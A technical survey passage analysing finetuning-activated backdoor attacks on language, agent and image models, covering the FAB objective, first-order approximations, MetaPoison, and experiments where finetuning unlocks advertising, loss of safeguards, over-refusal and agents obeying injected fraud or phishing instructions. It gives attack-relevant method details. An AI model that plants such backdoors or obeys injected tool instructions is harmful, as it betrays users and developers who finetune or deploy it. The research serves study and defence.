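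The second derivatives measure curvature, or how fast the slope of the finetuning loss changes. In a direction where the curvature is a constant h, each finetuning step with learning rate α multiplies the attacker's gradient by 1 − αh, so k steps multiply it by (1 − αh)^k. Where the loss is flat, h is zero and the factor stays at 1, so whatever the attacker puts there survives. Where the loss curves upwards, the factor shrinks towards zero at ordinary learning rates, because finetuning pulls those weights to values that suit the victim's data, largely regardless of where the attacker left them.

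In the toy model, the finetuning loss doesn't depend on a and has a curvature of 1 in b. After k finetuning steps, the Jacobian leaves the gradient for a unchanged and multiplies the gradient for b by 0.9^k, which is about 0.005 when k is 50. If the attacker raises b by 0.1 before release, the finetuned b rises by only about 0.0005.

Exact unrolling computes the full product. The attacker starts with the vector ∇L_A(θ_k) and works backwards through the finetuning steps, each time subtracting α times the product of H_i and the current vector. Standard deep learning software can compute that product without constructing H_i, which would have 10^18 entries for a network with a billion weights, but the attacker has to keep or recompute the intermediate weights. In Dormant Backdoor, Li and colleagues treat the finetuned weights as a differentiable function of the released ones in this way, and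 they call this differentiability essential to their method.

The formula is exact only for plain gradient descent. Many people finetune with the optimisers Adam or AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. This rescaling adds terms to J.

### Meta-learning and the first-order approximation

Differentiating through finetuning began as a way to make models learn faster. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, an algorithm that optimises a network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. MAML draws several tasks, takes one or a few gradient steps on each from the same starting weights, and measures each adapted copy's error on new examples of its task. It then changes the starting weights to reduce the total error of the adapted copies.

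In one test, Finn and colleagues trained a network on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and the network saw only a few points on it. They simulated a single gradient step during training, but the network kept improving when they gave it more steps on a new wave. A network trained in the ordinary way on all the waves adapted poorly. The continued improvement is encouraging for an attacker, whose simulation will nearly always be shorter than the victim's finetuning.

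Nichol and colleagues explain why in their version of this test. Waves with random phases average out to zero, so the best single answer to all the tasks is a flat line. A network trained with MAML also produces roughly a flat line before it adapts, but its internal features allow a few gradient steps to turn the line into the right wave. An attacker similarly wants a starting model whose outputs look unremarkable but which finetuning quickly moves towards a chosen behaviour.

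Converting MAML into an attack requires changing what the outer loop measures. In MAML, the inner and outer losses come from the same task. The attacker instead finetunes on ordinary data in the inner loop and measures the planted behaviour in the outer loop. The attacker also adds a stealth term, which MAML doesn't need because its users don't care how the model behaves before it adapts.

Finn and colleagues also tried what is now called the first-order approximation, which replaces J with the identity matrix. They still finetuned the copy and computed the gradient at the finetuned weights, but then applied that gradient directly to the starting weights, as though any change to the starting weights would change the finetuned weights by the same amount. This removed the second derivatives and made the network computation roughly 33% faster.

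The loss in accuracy was tiny on MiniImagenet, a set of photographs for testing how models learn new classes. With five new classes and one example of each, the first-order version reached 48.07%, compared with 48.70% for full MAML. With five examples of each, the first-order version reached 63.15% and full MAML 63.11%. Finn and colleagues suggested as a partial explanation that networks built from ReLUs, units that output either their input or zero, are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives may be close to zero. The toy model shows a limit of this explanation. Its output for the victim's task is just b, which is exactly linear, but the squared error still has a curvature of 1.

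On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the approximation did worse than full MAML in the hardest setting, which had 20 new characters and one example of each. Full MAML scored 95.8%, while the first-order version scored 89.4% when Nichol and colleagues ran it with the original code and settings. They say the methods perform very similarly on all of these tasks, which seems generous given a gap of more than six points.

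Nichol and colleagues also worked out what the approximation omits. In the attacker's notation, let g_F and g_A be the gradients of the finetuning loss and the attack loss at the released weights, and H_F and H_A the matrices of second derivatives. After one simulated step, and ignoring terms in α² or smaller, the two methods use these gradients:

$$\text{exact:}\quad g_A - \alpha H_A g_F - \alpha H_F g_A$$

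$$\text{first-order:}\quad g_A - \alpha H_A g_F$$

The term g_A trains the planted behaviour directly into the released model. The other two terms in the exact gradient together increase the inner product g_A·g_F, which determines whether a finetuning step strengthens the backdoor. Exact unrolling therefore includes the gradient alignment used by some earlier attacks, while the first-order approximation keeps only one of those two terms.

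In meta-learning, the first-order approximation does less harm than it might seem to. Both losses come from random batches of the same task and are interchangeable, so on average the part it drops equals the part it keeps, and it pushes towards alignment with half the strength of the exact version. In an attack, one loss is for ordinary finetuning and the other is for planted behaviour, so they aren't interchangeable. The dropped part could be larger than the part that remains, or point in another direction. The good results on MiniImagenet are therefore weaker support for using the approximation in an attack than in meta-learning. The expansion is also reliable only when the learning rate times the number of steps is small, so it can't show what happens in a long simulation.

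They also found that the first-order version lost accuracy when the batch for the outer loss contained examples that the inner loop had already used, possibly because the gradient on those examples contains little useful information after a few steps. An attacker can easily avoid this by computing the attack loss on a separate set of examples.

### How the approximation affects the released model

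The toy model shows the effect of omitting the Jacobian when the simulation is longer. Suppose the attacker has reached a = 0.5 but still has b = 0. The table gives the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the released b. A negative gradient means the outer loop will raise b.

| Simulated steps | b after finetuning | Exact gradient for b | First-order gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.43 | −0.48 |
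| 5 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| 25 | 0.93 | −0.019 | −0.27 |
| 50 | 0.995 | −0.0013 | −0.25 |

Both methods give the same gradient for a, because finetuning doesn't change a. After one finetuning step, their gradients for b are also nearly equal. Even the exact gradient for b is large, because one step leaves most of b's released value in place, so raising b before release would still raise the harmful score after finetuning.

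After 50 steps, the exact and first-order gradients differ by a factor of almost 200. The exact gradient is close to zero because the victim's training will bring b close to 1 anyway, so an attacker gains almost nothing by raising it beforehand. The first-order gradient is still −0.25, so an attacker who follows it raises b along with a. Once both are above zero, the released model has a harmful score that a tester could measure.

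When run to the end with small outer steps and no stealth term, both methods produce a model whose harmful score reaches 1 after finetuning. The score at release is about 0.002 with exact gradients and about 0.38 with first-order gradients, so the first-order approximation produces something closer to a persistent backdoor.

The attacker can correct this by adding a stealth term, ½(ab)², at the released weights, with λ = 1. The first-order method still raises the released model's harmful score at first, to about 0.14. But as a approaches 1, the attack loss approaches zero and stops pushing b upwards, so the stealth term brings b back down to 0. The approximation therefore reaches the right answer, provided that the attacker doesn't stop too early.

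Gloaguen and colleagues, who use the first-order approximation, saw a similar progression in a real language model. After 500 outer steps, their advertising version of Llama-3.2-1B mentioned the brand in 11.2% of answers before any finetuning. Finetuning on three datasets left the rate between 3.9% and 10.4%, so at that stage the planted behaviour was already visible and finetuning weakened it. After 1,000 outer steps, the rate was 0.9% before finetuning and between 15.2% and 54.9% after it.

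A weak stealth term had a more drastic effect in another experiment, where they trained Microsoft's Phi-2 to start refusing harmless requests after finetuning. With the term's weight set to 0.1, the model already refused 95.8% of those requests at release, compared with 5.0% at a weight of 1.

These results are consistent with the toy model's account, but they don't show that the approximation is the cause. The full objective also rewards the planted behaviour in copies of the released model with random noise added to their weights, which could make the released model itself show the behaviour. A comparison with exact gradients, with everything else held constant, would separate the two explanations.

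### MetaPoison and simulated training on poisoned data

Simulated training had already served an attack on data before anyone used it to plant behaviour in a language model's weights. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, consider an attacker who wants a classifier to get one particular photograph wrong, for example to label a certain bird as a dog. The attacker slightly alters some of the pictures in the victim's training set. The labels stay correct, and the changes are too small for a person to notice. The outer loop adjusts the pixels X of those pictures, and the inner loop trains a network on them:

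$$\min_X\; L_A\big(\theta_K(X)\big), \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_i; X)$$

The attacker can't use the first-order approximation here, because X affects the final weights only through the gradients in the inner loop. If the attacker treated those gradients as constants, the final weights would not depend on X, and the gradient for X would be zero. Huang and colleagues call MetaPoison a first-order method, but they backpropagate through the simulated steps, so it is a case of unrolling. In Dormant Backdoor, Li and colleagues use "first-order" differently, for the idea that proxy data give a rough direction for the victim's updates.

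Earlier researchers unrolled 60 to 200 training steps for deep networks, or all of training for simpler models, but their attacks worked only on the simpler models. Huang and colleagues simulated only two steps. They argue that a long simulation accumulates numerical errors and overfits to the random details of a single training run.

The second problem was serious even with two steps. Pictures they had optimised against a single network had little effect on a newly initialised one. They therefore used 24 networks at once, each at a different stage of training, simulated two steps from each, and averaged the attack losses. Between changes to the pictures, they trained every network a little further, and they restarted a network from random weights when it reached the end of its training schedule. In one test, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with these restarts and 51% without them. One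 simulated step was too few to work well. Two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

Success here means that the victim's network gives the chosen photograph the chosen wrong label. Huang and colleagues obtained the following results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures:

| Victim | Share of training pictures altered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Finetunes a network whose starting weights the attacker knows | 0.05% (about 25 pictures) | 100% |
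| Trains from random weights | 1% | 40–90%, depending on the network and the classes |
| Uses Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its settings | 0.5% | over 15% |

Crafting 500 altered pictures took about six hours on one graphics processor. Pictures crafted for one type of network often worked on another, though how well they worked depended on which type they were crafted for.

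Two simulated steps can suffice for MetaPoison because the altered pictures stay in the training set. They give the network a small push in every pass through the data, and the pushes add up. Huang and colleagues found that two steps after they inserted the altered pictures, the simulated networks on average still labelled the target photograph correctly. Only the accumulated effect of a full training run changed the label.

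An attacker who publishes a model has no such continuing influence, because they set only the starting weights and every later update comes from the victim's clean data. MetaPoison's result is therefore poor evidence that a two-step simulation would be enough for a finetuning-activated attack, and in the toy model two steps give a learning signal of only 0.19. An attacker who releases weights also has to guess the victim's data, whereas the attacker in these experiments knew nearly all of the training data because they altered only a small part of a public dataset.

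### Copies finetuned in advance

Some attackers can avoid the Jacobian altogether. Jin and colleagues use simulated finetuning to design the input trigger of their attack. They take a clean image model, finetune K copies of it on proxy data, and then leave the copies unchanged. Next, they search for a small pattern δ that doesn't lead to the target class in the original model but does in all the copies:

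$$\min_\delta\; \lambda_0\, L_0(\theta, \delta) + \lambda_1\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} L_A(\theta'_j, \delta)$$

L_0 is high when the pattern already works in the original model, and θ'_j are the weights of the j-th finetuned copy. Jin and colleagues give the second term twice the weight of the first.

The copies learned from clean pictures, so their weights don't depend on δ, and the attacker can compute the exact gradient with respect to δ without differentiating through the finetuning. The attacker also does the K finetuning runs only once, at the beginning, instead of repeating them in every round of an outer loop. The attack uses several copies, as MetaPoison uses 24 networks, because a pattern that works in only one finetuned copy may not work in the victim's model.

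But fixed copies don't show the attacker how to change the released weights, θ. The copies were finetuned from the old θ, so they stay the same when the attacker changes it. The attacker could take the attack loss's gradients at the copies and apply them to θ. This would be a first-order approximation, averaged over several finetuning runs. The approximation would be reasonable for the first small change to θ, but would become less accurate with each further change until the attacker finetuned new copies.

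Jin and colleagues use simulated finetuning only to help choose a pattern that already affects finetuned models more than the original. They then train the backdoor into the model, and afterward train the model to ignore the pattern, without simulating finetuning in either stage. Whether the hidden backdoor comes back then depends, much as in Shin and Park's attack, on how easily the victim's training undoes the suppression.

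## What did the attack achieve on language models?

Gloaguen and colleagues call their attack FAB, short for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. They released the paper in May 2025 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They planted three behaviours in models of up to 3 billion parameters: advertising a brand, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The attack's success ranged from almost total to none, depending in large part on what the victim trained the model to do.

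### The complete objective

FAB minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta, \theta_r) + \lambda_{\text{ft}}\, L_A\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{noise}}\, L_A(\theta + \varepsilon)$$

The first is the stealth term, here the KL divergence from a clean "teacher" model, θ_r. The other two terms use the attack loss L_A, which the attacker computes on example answers that show the planted behaviour. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is the usual loss for training language models:

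$$L_A(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big)$$

A low value means the model readily produces such answers. The middle term is this loss after simulated finetuning, and the last is the loss after adding random noise ε to the weights.

FAB runs the nested loops described earlier, with the first-order approximation for the middle term. In each outer step, the attacker draws 16 examples for the stealth term and 16 that show the planted behaviour. The standard set-up has 2,000 outer steps. Each simulation takes 50 steps on Alpaca with one example per step, so it covers only 50 examples, while the victims in the experiments train on 64,000 (2,000 steps with 32 examples each).

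The noise term helps the attack carry over to finetuning that the simulation doesn't resemble. For small noise with covariance Σ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the average attack loss as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_A(\theta+\varepsilon)\big] \approx L_A(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma H_A)$$

where H_A contains the second derivatives of the attack loss. The trace adds up the curvature in all directions, weighted by the size of the noise. The attacker can't simply lower L_A(θ), because then the released model would show the planted behaviour and the stealth term would rise. They can still make the curvature negative, which puts the released weights near the top of a hill in the attack loss, so that most small changes lead downhill. The victim's finetuning is one such change. Random noise is another, so a defender can use it as a test.

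For the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, 70% of the data for the stealth term came from Alpaca, 20% from a programming dataset and 10% from the advertising examples themselves. Including the advertising examples trains the released model to match the clean teacher on the same texts that the other two terms use to teach the advertisement.

The training settings needed adjusting from case to case. Gloaguen and colleagues normally set λ_ft to 0.7 and λ_noise to 0.1, but lowered λ_ft to 0.1 for the attack on safeguards. The advertising attack on Phi-2 had a low success rate after the standard 2,000 steps, so they trained for another 4,000 steps with much larger weights on both attack terms. They acknowledge that FAB depends on carefully chosen parameters, datasets and loss functions.

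### Results of the three main experiments

The victims finetuned each model separately on four public datasets: Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming exercises), OpenMathInstruct (maths problems) and PubMedQA. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the attacked model, with the clean model's rate in brackets.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Before finetuning | After Alpaca | After CodeAlpaca | After OpenMathInstruct | After PubMedQA |
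|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.1% (0.1%) | 11.3% (0.0%) | 27.5% (0.0%) | 48.3% (0.0%) |
| Advertising | Phi-2 | 0.3% (0.0%) | 0.6% (0.0%) | 47.2% (0.0%) | 65.3% (0.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.2% (13.9%) | 51.5% (10.6%) | 82.8% (32.6%) | 93.0% (19.8%) | 73.6% (8.8%) |
| Answering harmful requests | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
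| Refusing harmless requests | Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% (2.8%) | 2.0% (4.0%) | 0.7% (0.4%) | 25.2% (3.1%) | not reported |
| Refusing harmless requests | Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not reported |

**Advertising.** Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-2 come without instruction training, so Gloaguen and colleagues first trained a clean copy of each on Alpaca. They used these copies as teachers for the stealth term and as controls. To score the attack, they searched the answers for the brand name, which usually appeared in an otherwise ordinary answer. For example, after finetuning on programming exercises, Llama-3.2-1B gave the wrong date for Germany's national day and added that people often celebrate it at restaurants like McDonald's.

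Finetuning on Alpaca didn't activate the advertisement in either model. The other three datasets ranked differently in the two models. CodeAlpaca activated the advertisement least often in Llama, at 11.3%, but slightly more often than PubMedQA in Phi-2. An attacker therefore can't predict the activation rate for a new model from the dataset alone.

**Loss of safeguards.** Gloaguen and colleagues started this attack from Meta's chat versions of Llama-3.2, which already refuse most harmful requests. The attack loss rewarded answers that comply with such requests, while the stealth term kept the released model close to the original chat model. The researchers tested the models on the harmful requests from Qi and colleagues and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 1 to 5. They counted scores of 4 or higher as harmful.

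The attack worked after every finetuning run, including those on Alpaca. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the attacked model's compliance rate exceeded the clean model's by 44.5 percentage points (after finetuning on Alpaca) to 70.5 points (after maths). The paper's headline figure, a rate up to eight times the clean model's, comes from the smaller 1B model after finetuning on PubMedQA, where the clean rate was only 8.8%. After CodeAlpaca, the 3B model's rate was just over twice the clean rate, although the gap was 47 points. These rates don't measure how useful the answers are, and some of the 1B model's sample answers are too vague to be of much use.

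The attacker in this experiment had an advantage that a real one might not have. The stealth data included OpenMathInstruct, PubMedQA and CodeAlpaca, all of which the victims later used for finetuning. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that the chat models needed a wider range of data to keep their abilities. The simulated finetuning used only Alpaca, so the attacker didn't simulate the victim's training, but the attacker had trained the released model on some of the same datasets. The advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B didn't have this overlap with the maths and medical data, and finetuning on both still activated it.

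**Refusing harmless requests.** In the last experiment, the attacker wanted the finetuned model to refuse ordinary questions with a plausible excuse. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Gloaguen and colleagues left out PubMedQA because models finetuned on it tended to begin every answer with "yes" or "no", which interfered with the judging. This was the weakest of the three attacks. After finetuning on maths, the attacked Llama refused 25.2% of requests and the attacked Phi-2 refused 21.7%. Apart from these two cases and Phi-2 finetuned on CodeAlpaca, the attacked models refused at most one percentage point more often than the clean ones.

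The figure for Phi-2 may be too low, however. In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues report training five attacked Phi-2 models with the stealth weight λ_reg set to 1. The models refused an average of 83.4% of harmless requests after maths finetuning and 24.2% after finetuning on CodeAlpaca. The researchers say the other settings matched the main experiment, but they don't explain why the results are higher. A larger stealth weight in the main experiment could account for part of the gap, since a weight of 5 gave 22.5% after maths finetuning. Until someone explains the difference, the main experiment's best result, 25.2%, shouldn't be treated as the most the attack can achieve.

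### When the victim's task conflicts with the planted behaviour

Alpaca suppresses the advertising and refusal attacks because its examples show the model how to answer general questions without advertising or refusing. A short calculation shows how this creates pressure on the backdoor. Suppose the finetuned model would put an advertisement in a share p of its answers to a certain kind of prompt. It then has only 1 − p of its probability left for answers without one. Compared with the same model without the advertisements, the loss on each clean training answer is higher by

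$$-\log(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5 this is 0.69, and it falls to zero as p does. Gradient descent therefore reduces p as it lowers the loss on the victim's data.

The relevant p is how often the model advertises on the victim's own training prompts. Alpaca's prompts are general questions, similar to those the researchers used to measure advertising, so training on clean Alpaca answers directly opposes the backdoor. Training on a maths dataset opposes it less if the model rarely advertises while solving equations. The model can then still advertise when it answers general questions, which the maths dataset doesn't cover.

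The same reasoning fits the refusal attack. Gloaguen and colleagues expected it to be difficult because most finetuning datasets teach a model to answer questions, and they suggest that maths data conflicts with refusals less than general instructions do. The attack on safeguards doesn't have this problem, because finetuning on Alpaca trains the model to do what the user asks, which doesn't conflict with answering harmful requests. That attack reached 51.5% and 55.5% on Alpaca.

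Alpaca may also be a poor activator because the attacker used it for the simulated finetuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues simulated finetuning on one of the other datasets instead, the advertising rate was again lowest when the victim used that same dataset, at only 0.5% for CodeAlpaca. A conflict with general question answering can't easily explain that result, so it probably doesn't fully explain Alpaca's effect either.

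The version of the attack with the keyword "sudo" provides some further evidence. The attacker trained it on equal numbers of advertising answers to prompts with the keyword and clean answers to prompts without it. The finetuned Llama-3.2-1B then mentioned the brand as follows:

| Victim's data | ASR without a keyword in the design | Keyword version, keyword present | Keyword version, keyword absent |
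|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAlpaca | 11.3% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| OpenMathInstruct | 27.5% | 40.1% | 0.1% |
| PubMedQA | 48.3% | 49.2% | 0.4% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the rates in the two versions as similar. They are similar after finetuning on PubMedQA, but after CodeAlpaca the rate is six times as high with the keyword. One would expect this difference if conflict matters. The keyword presumably occurs in few of the victim's prompts, so training on clean answers to the other prompts does little to remove a behaviour that depends on it. Finetuning the keyword version on Alpaca would have been a better test of this, since the ordinary version fails there, but they don't report that experiment.

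If the explanation holds, a keyword not only hides the advertisement from the victim but also protects the backdoor from the victim's own data.

### Does the released model lose ability?

Gloaguen and colleagues compared attacked and clean models on seven standard tests before any victim finetuned them. ARC contains school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a text, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, HumanEval involves writing short programs, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. Each cell shows the clean model's score, then the attacked model's.

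| Test | Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | Advertising, Phi-2 | Safeguards, Llama-3.2-1B | Safeguards, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 59.0 → 51.6 | 76.3 → 66.5 | 63.4 → 60.9 | 67.9 → 74.7 |
| MMLU | 34.5 → 30.5 | 39.9 → 35.4 | 34.5 → 33.9 | 39.7 → 39.3 |
| HellaSwag | 67.0 → 59.8 | 73.8 → 66.5 | 60.7 → 59.6 | 70.4 → 68.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.9 → 30.2 | 33.4 → 36.4 | 30.1 → 25.5 | 33.5 → 30.0 |
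| HumanEval | 20.7 → 17.1 | 54.3 → 48.2 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 56.7 → 42.7 |
| PubMedQA | 57.6 → 56.4 | 73.6 → 67.4 | 59.8 → 58.2 | 73.8 → 72.0 |
| GSM8K | 6.9 → 3.5 | 56.7 → 51.3 | 36.9 → 29.2 | 68.5 → 56.4 |

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the attack has little impact, and they highlight every score that reaches at least 85% of the clean one. That seems too generous. Six of the 28 scores in the table fall below even this threshold, which is quite low for multiple-choice tests. MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The advertising attack cut Llama's margin over guessing from 9.5 points to 5.5. The safeguards attack lowered the 3B model's scores by 14 points in programming and 12 in maths, and a user who compared it with Meta's original could easily notice the difference.

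Users might not find such losses suspicious, because ordinary finetuning often does as much damage. When Gloaguen and colleagues finetuned the clean 3B model on CodeAlpaca, its HumanEval score fell from 56.7 to 34.8. Across four clean models and four datasets, each with a matching test, the score dropped in nine of 16 cases. These drops make the attacked models look less unusual among the many finetuned models on a hub. They also raise a question about the experiments, because a victim who finetunes a model for programming and finds it worse at programming might discard it or change the settings.

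Not every version of the attack reduced the model's ability as much. The refusal attack on Llama lowered its ARC score to 53.5, while the keyword version left it at 59.8, slightly above the clean model's score. The drop in the advertising experiment may come partly from the training method, because the attacker started from a model without instruction training and taught it to imitate the clean teacher while planting the backdoor. A control trained to imitate the teacher in the same way, but without the two attack terms, would show how much the backdoor itself reduces ability.

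An attacker can also offer users a real improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues tried this with Galician, a language on which most models do relatively poorly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on a Galician version of Alpaca, used the result as the teacher and planted the advertising attack. The released model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for a Llama-3.2-3B trained on English Alpaca. It mentioned the brand in 1.4% of answers before finetuning, 7.7% after finetuning on CodeAlpaca, 74.4% after maths and 92.3% after PubMedQA.

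The control never trained on Galician data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attack made the model worse at Galician. The same training without an attack might have produced more than the six-point gain. But the attacker only needs the model to be better than what users can otherwise download, which may be easy for a language with few good models.

### Larger models

Li and colleagues point out in their survey that Gloaguen and colleagues tested FAB only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, have since extended the tests to 7 billion. They planted the safeguards attack in three chat models from other developers, with Alpaca as the simulated finetuning data, and then finetuned the models on GSM8K. They used the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and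 number of steps as the original experiments. A classifier judged the answers to 200 harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before finetuning | ASR after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0% | 61.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0% | 82.5% |

The paper reports a clean control only for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The clean model's rate rose from 0.5% to 9.5% after the same finetuning, so the attack accounts for about 52 points of the attacked model's 61.5%. The attack's exact share of the increase is unknown for the other two models, but ordinary damage to refusals is unlikely to explain most of it, since maths finetuning brought the clean Llama models only to 19.8% and 24.2%.

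Lee and colleagues also provide good evidence that the victim's own test wouldn't reveal the attack. After finetuning, the attacked Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 72.5% of the maths problems and the clean one solved 73.2%. Before finetuning, however, the attacked model refused 13.2% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 4.8% for the clean model, a difference that a tester with access to both could measure.

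### Agents that take harmful actions

Lee and colleagues then moved the attack from text to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or operating a screen. Whether an action is safe depends on the situation, so they gave each training input a safe action and a harmful one. The stealth term trains the released model to choose the safe action, in place of the KL divergence from a teacher. The other two terms train it to choose the harmful action after simulated finetuning or added noise. To plant K behaviours at once, they average the objective over all of them:

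$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda_{\text{reg}} L_{\text{safe}}^{(j)}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{ft}} L_A^{(j)}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big) + \lambda_{\text{noise}} L_A^{(j)}(\theta+\varepsilon)\Big]$$

The data for the tool-calling agents came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing an outsider's instruction. A safe agent ignores the instruction. Lee and colleagues backdoored a single model to obey three types of these instructions, for cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. The victim finetuned the model for only 100 steps on ordinary examples of tool use, from a dataset the attacker had not used in the simulation. Lee and colleagues attacked the agents that operate a screen in a similar way, planting behaviours such as entering personal details on a phishing page.

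| Agent | Harmful actions of the planted types: before → after | Separate test: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, tools | 1.0% → 98.7% | 27.0% → 89.0% |
| Granite-4.2-8B, tools | 0.3% → 97.3% | 26.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, screen | 10.5% → 81.6% | 36.0% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, screen | 9.6% → 87.9% | 7.0% → 41.0% |

The separate tests used another benchmark for the tool-calling agents. For the screen agents, they used types of risk that the attacker hadn't trained on. The increases on these tests suggest that the attack's effects can extend beyond the planted actions.

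Lee and colleagues don't report the most important control, which is how often clean agents take harmful actions after the same finetuning. Practice at calling tools might by itself make an agent more willing to follow an outsider's instruction. This effect probably can't account for a rise from 1.0% to 98.7%, but it could explain part of the increase on the separate tests. The planted behaviour was also less well hidden in the screen agents, where the released Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct already took the harmful action on phishing tasks 21.4% of the time.

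### Activation without simulated finetuning

Finetuning can also set off an attack designed for other changes to a model. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviours that appear when a user compresses a model or merges it with another. At each training step, the attacker imitates these operations with changes to the weights that take little compute, such as adding noise, setting small weights to zero or skipping whole layers. The attacker trains the changed models to misbehave while keeping the unchanged one clean. The training includes no simulated finetuning. Like FAB, the method applies the gradients from the changed weights directly to the released ones.

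Merging comes closest to finetuning. If the attacker and another developer both started from the same weights θ₀ and made the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂, a simple merge gives

$$\theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_2$$

where α is the attacker's share. The merged model thus contains part of the other developer's finetuning, although that developer never trained the attacked model. In an advertising attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers with the brand name rose from 1% to 100% after such a merge with a public model.

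Zhan and colleagues report in a preliminary experiment that ordinary finetuning can also activate their attack, and suggest that the model has become sensitive to weight changes in general. Gloaguen and colleagues found that noise without simulated finetuning did not produce a working attack on Llama-3.2-1B. The two results are compatible because Zhan and colleagues combined noise with several other kinds of change and attacked a larger model. Simulated finetuning may therefore be necessary for FAB but not for every finetuning-activated attack.

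## What did the attack achieve on image models?

Two attacks from 2026 plant backdoors in image models that work only after the victim finetunes the model and only when the input contains a trigger. Li and colleagues, who presented Dormant Backdoor at AAAI, report that its attack success rate (ASR) rises from below 1% to above 99% when the victim finetunes. Poison-then-Hide, by Jin and colleagues, reaches an ASR between 54% and 98% after finetuning, depending on the model and the data. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because the experiments differ in almost every respect and both lack an important control.

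### Dormant Backdoor

The attacker starts from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts that name the possible classes. In each round of training, the attacker finetunes a copy of the model for k steps on ImageNet, which takes the released weights θ to θ_k. They then compute the sum of three terms:

$$\ell\big(M(x+\delta;\,\theta_k),\,y_t\big) \;+\; 1.5\,\ell\big(M(x;\,\theta_k),\,y\big) \;+\; 15\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x;\theta_c)\,\|\,P(x;\theta)\big)$$

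Here x is a picture with the correct label y, δ is the trigger, y_t is the attacker's target class, ℓ is the classification error, M is the model's output, P is its list of class probabilities, and θ_c are the weights of the clean CLIP.

- The first term is the attack loss. It is low when the finetuned copy assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class.
- The second term is low when the finetuned copy still labels clean pictures correctly. FAB, the attack on language models, has no such term.
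- The third is the stealth term.

The attacker follows the gradient of this sum back through all k simulated steps and updates the weights and the trigger together, so each can adapt to the other. The trigger covers the whole picture but is faint, because it may change each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Li and colleagues don't report k or the simulated learning rate.

In the main test, the victim finetuned the attacked CLIP with LoRA on 16 pictures per class. The attacker used only ImageNet, and the victim used one of five other datasets. The table also includes *BadCLIP* (2024), an ordinary backdoor for CLIP. Its attacker optimises the trigger and plants the backdoor through prompt learning, which trains part of the text that CLIP compares with the picture.

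| Victim's dataset | Accuracy, clean CLIP | Accuracy, Dormant Backdoor | ASR before → after, Dormant Backdoor | ASR before → after, *BadCLIP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.13% → 99.16% | 98.52% → 98.13% |
| Flowers102 | 90.6% | 88.9% | 0.11% → 99.19% | 99.96% → 85.25% |
| Food101 | 84.9% | 85.2% | 0.61% → 99.63% | 99.21% → 89.62% |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 92.4% | 92.0% | 0.12% → 99.58% | 98.84% → 91.18% |
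| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.6% | 76.7% | 0.24% → 99.67% | 99.89% → 74.21% |

The accuracies are for the finetuned models, and all figures are averages over three runs. In a second test, the attacker used half of the classes in a dataset and the victim used the other half. On all five datasets, the ASR was again below 1% before finetuning and above 99% afterward.

Dormant Backdoor is much better hidden at release than *BadCLIP*, but so is any finetuning-activated attack that works. *BadCLIP* and the other two attacks in the comparison, BadNets and the similar Blended, are all ordinary backdoors. Li and colleagues discuss the latent and hibernated backdoors as predecessors but didn't test either. They also claim that theirs is the first finetuning-activated backdoor that requires no knowledge of the victim's task. Gloaguen and colleagues had already assumed no such knowledge for language models,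 so the claim can hold only for image models.

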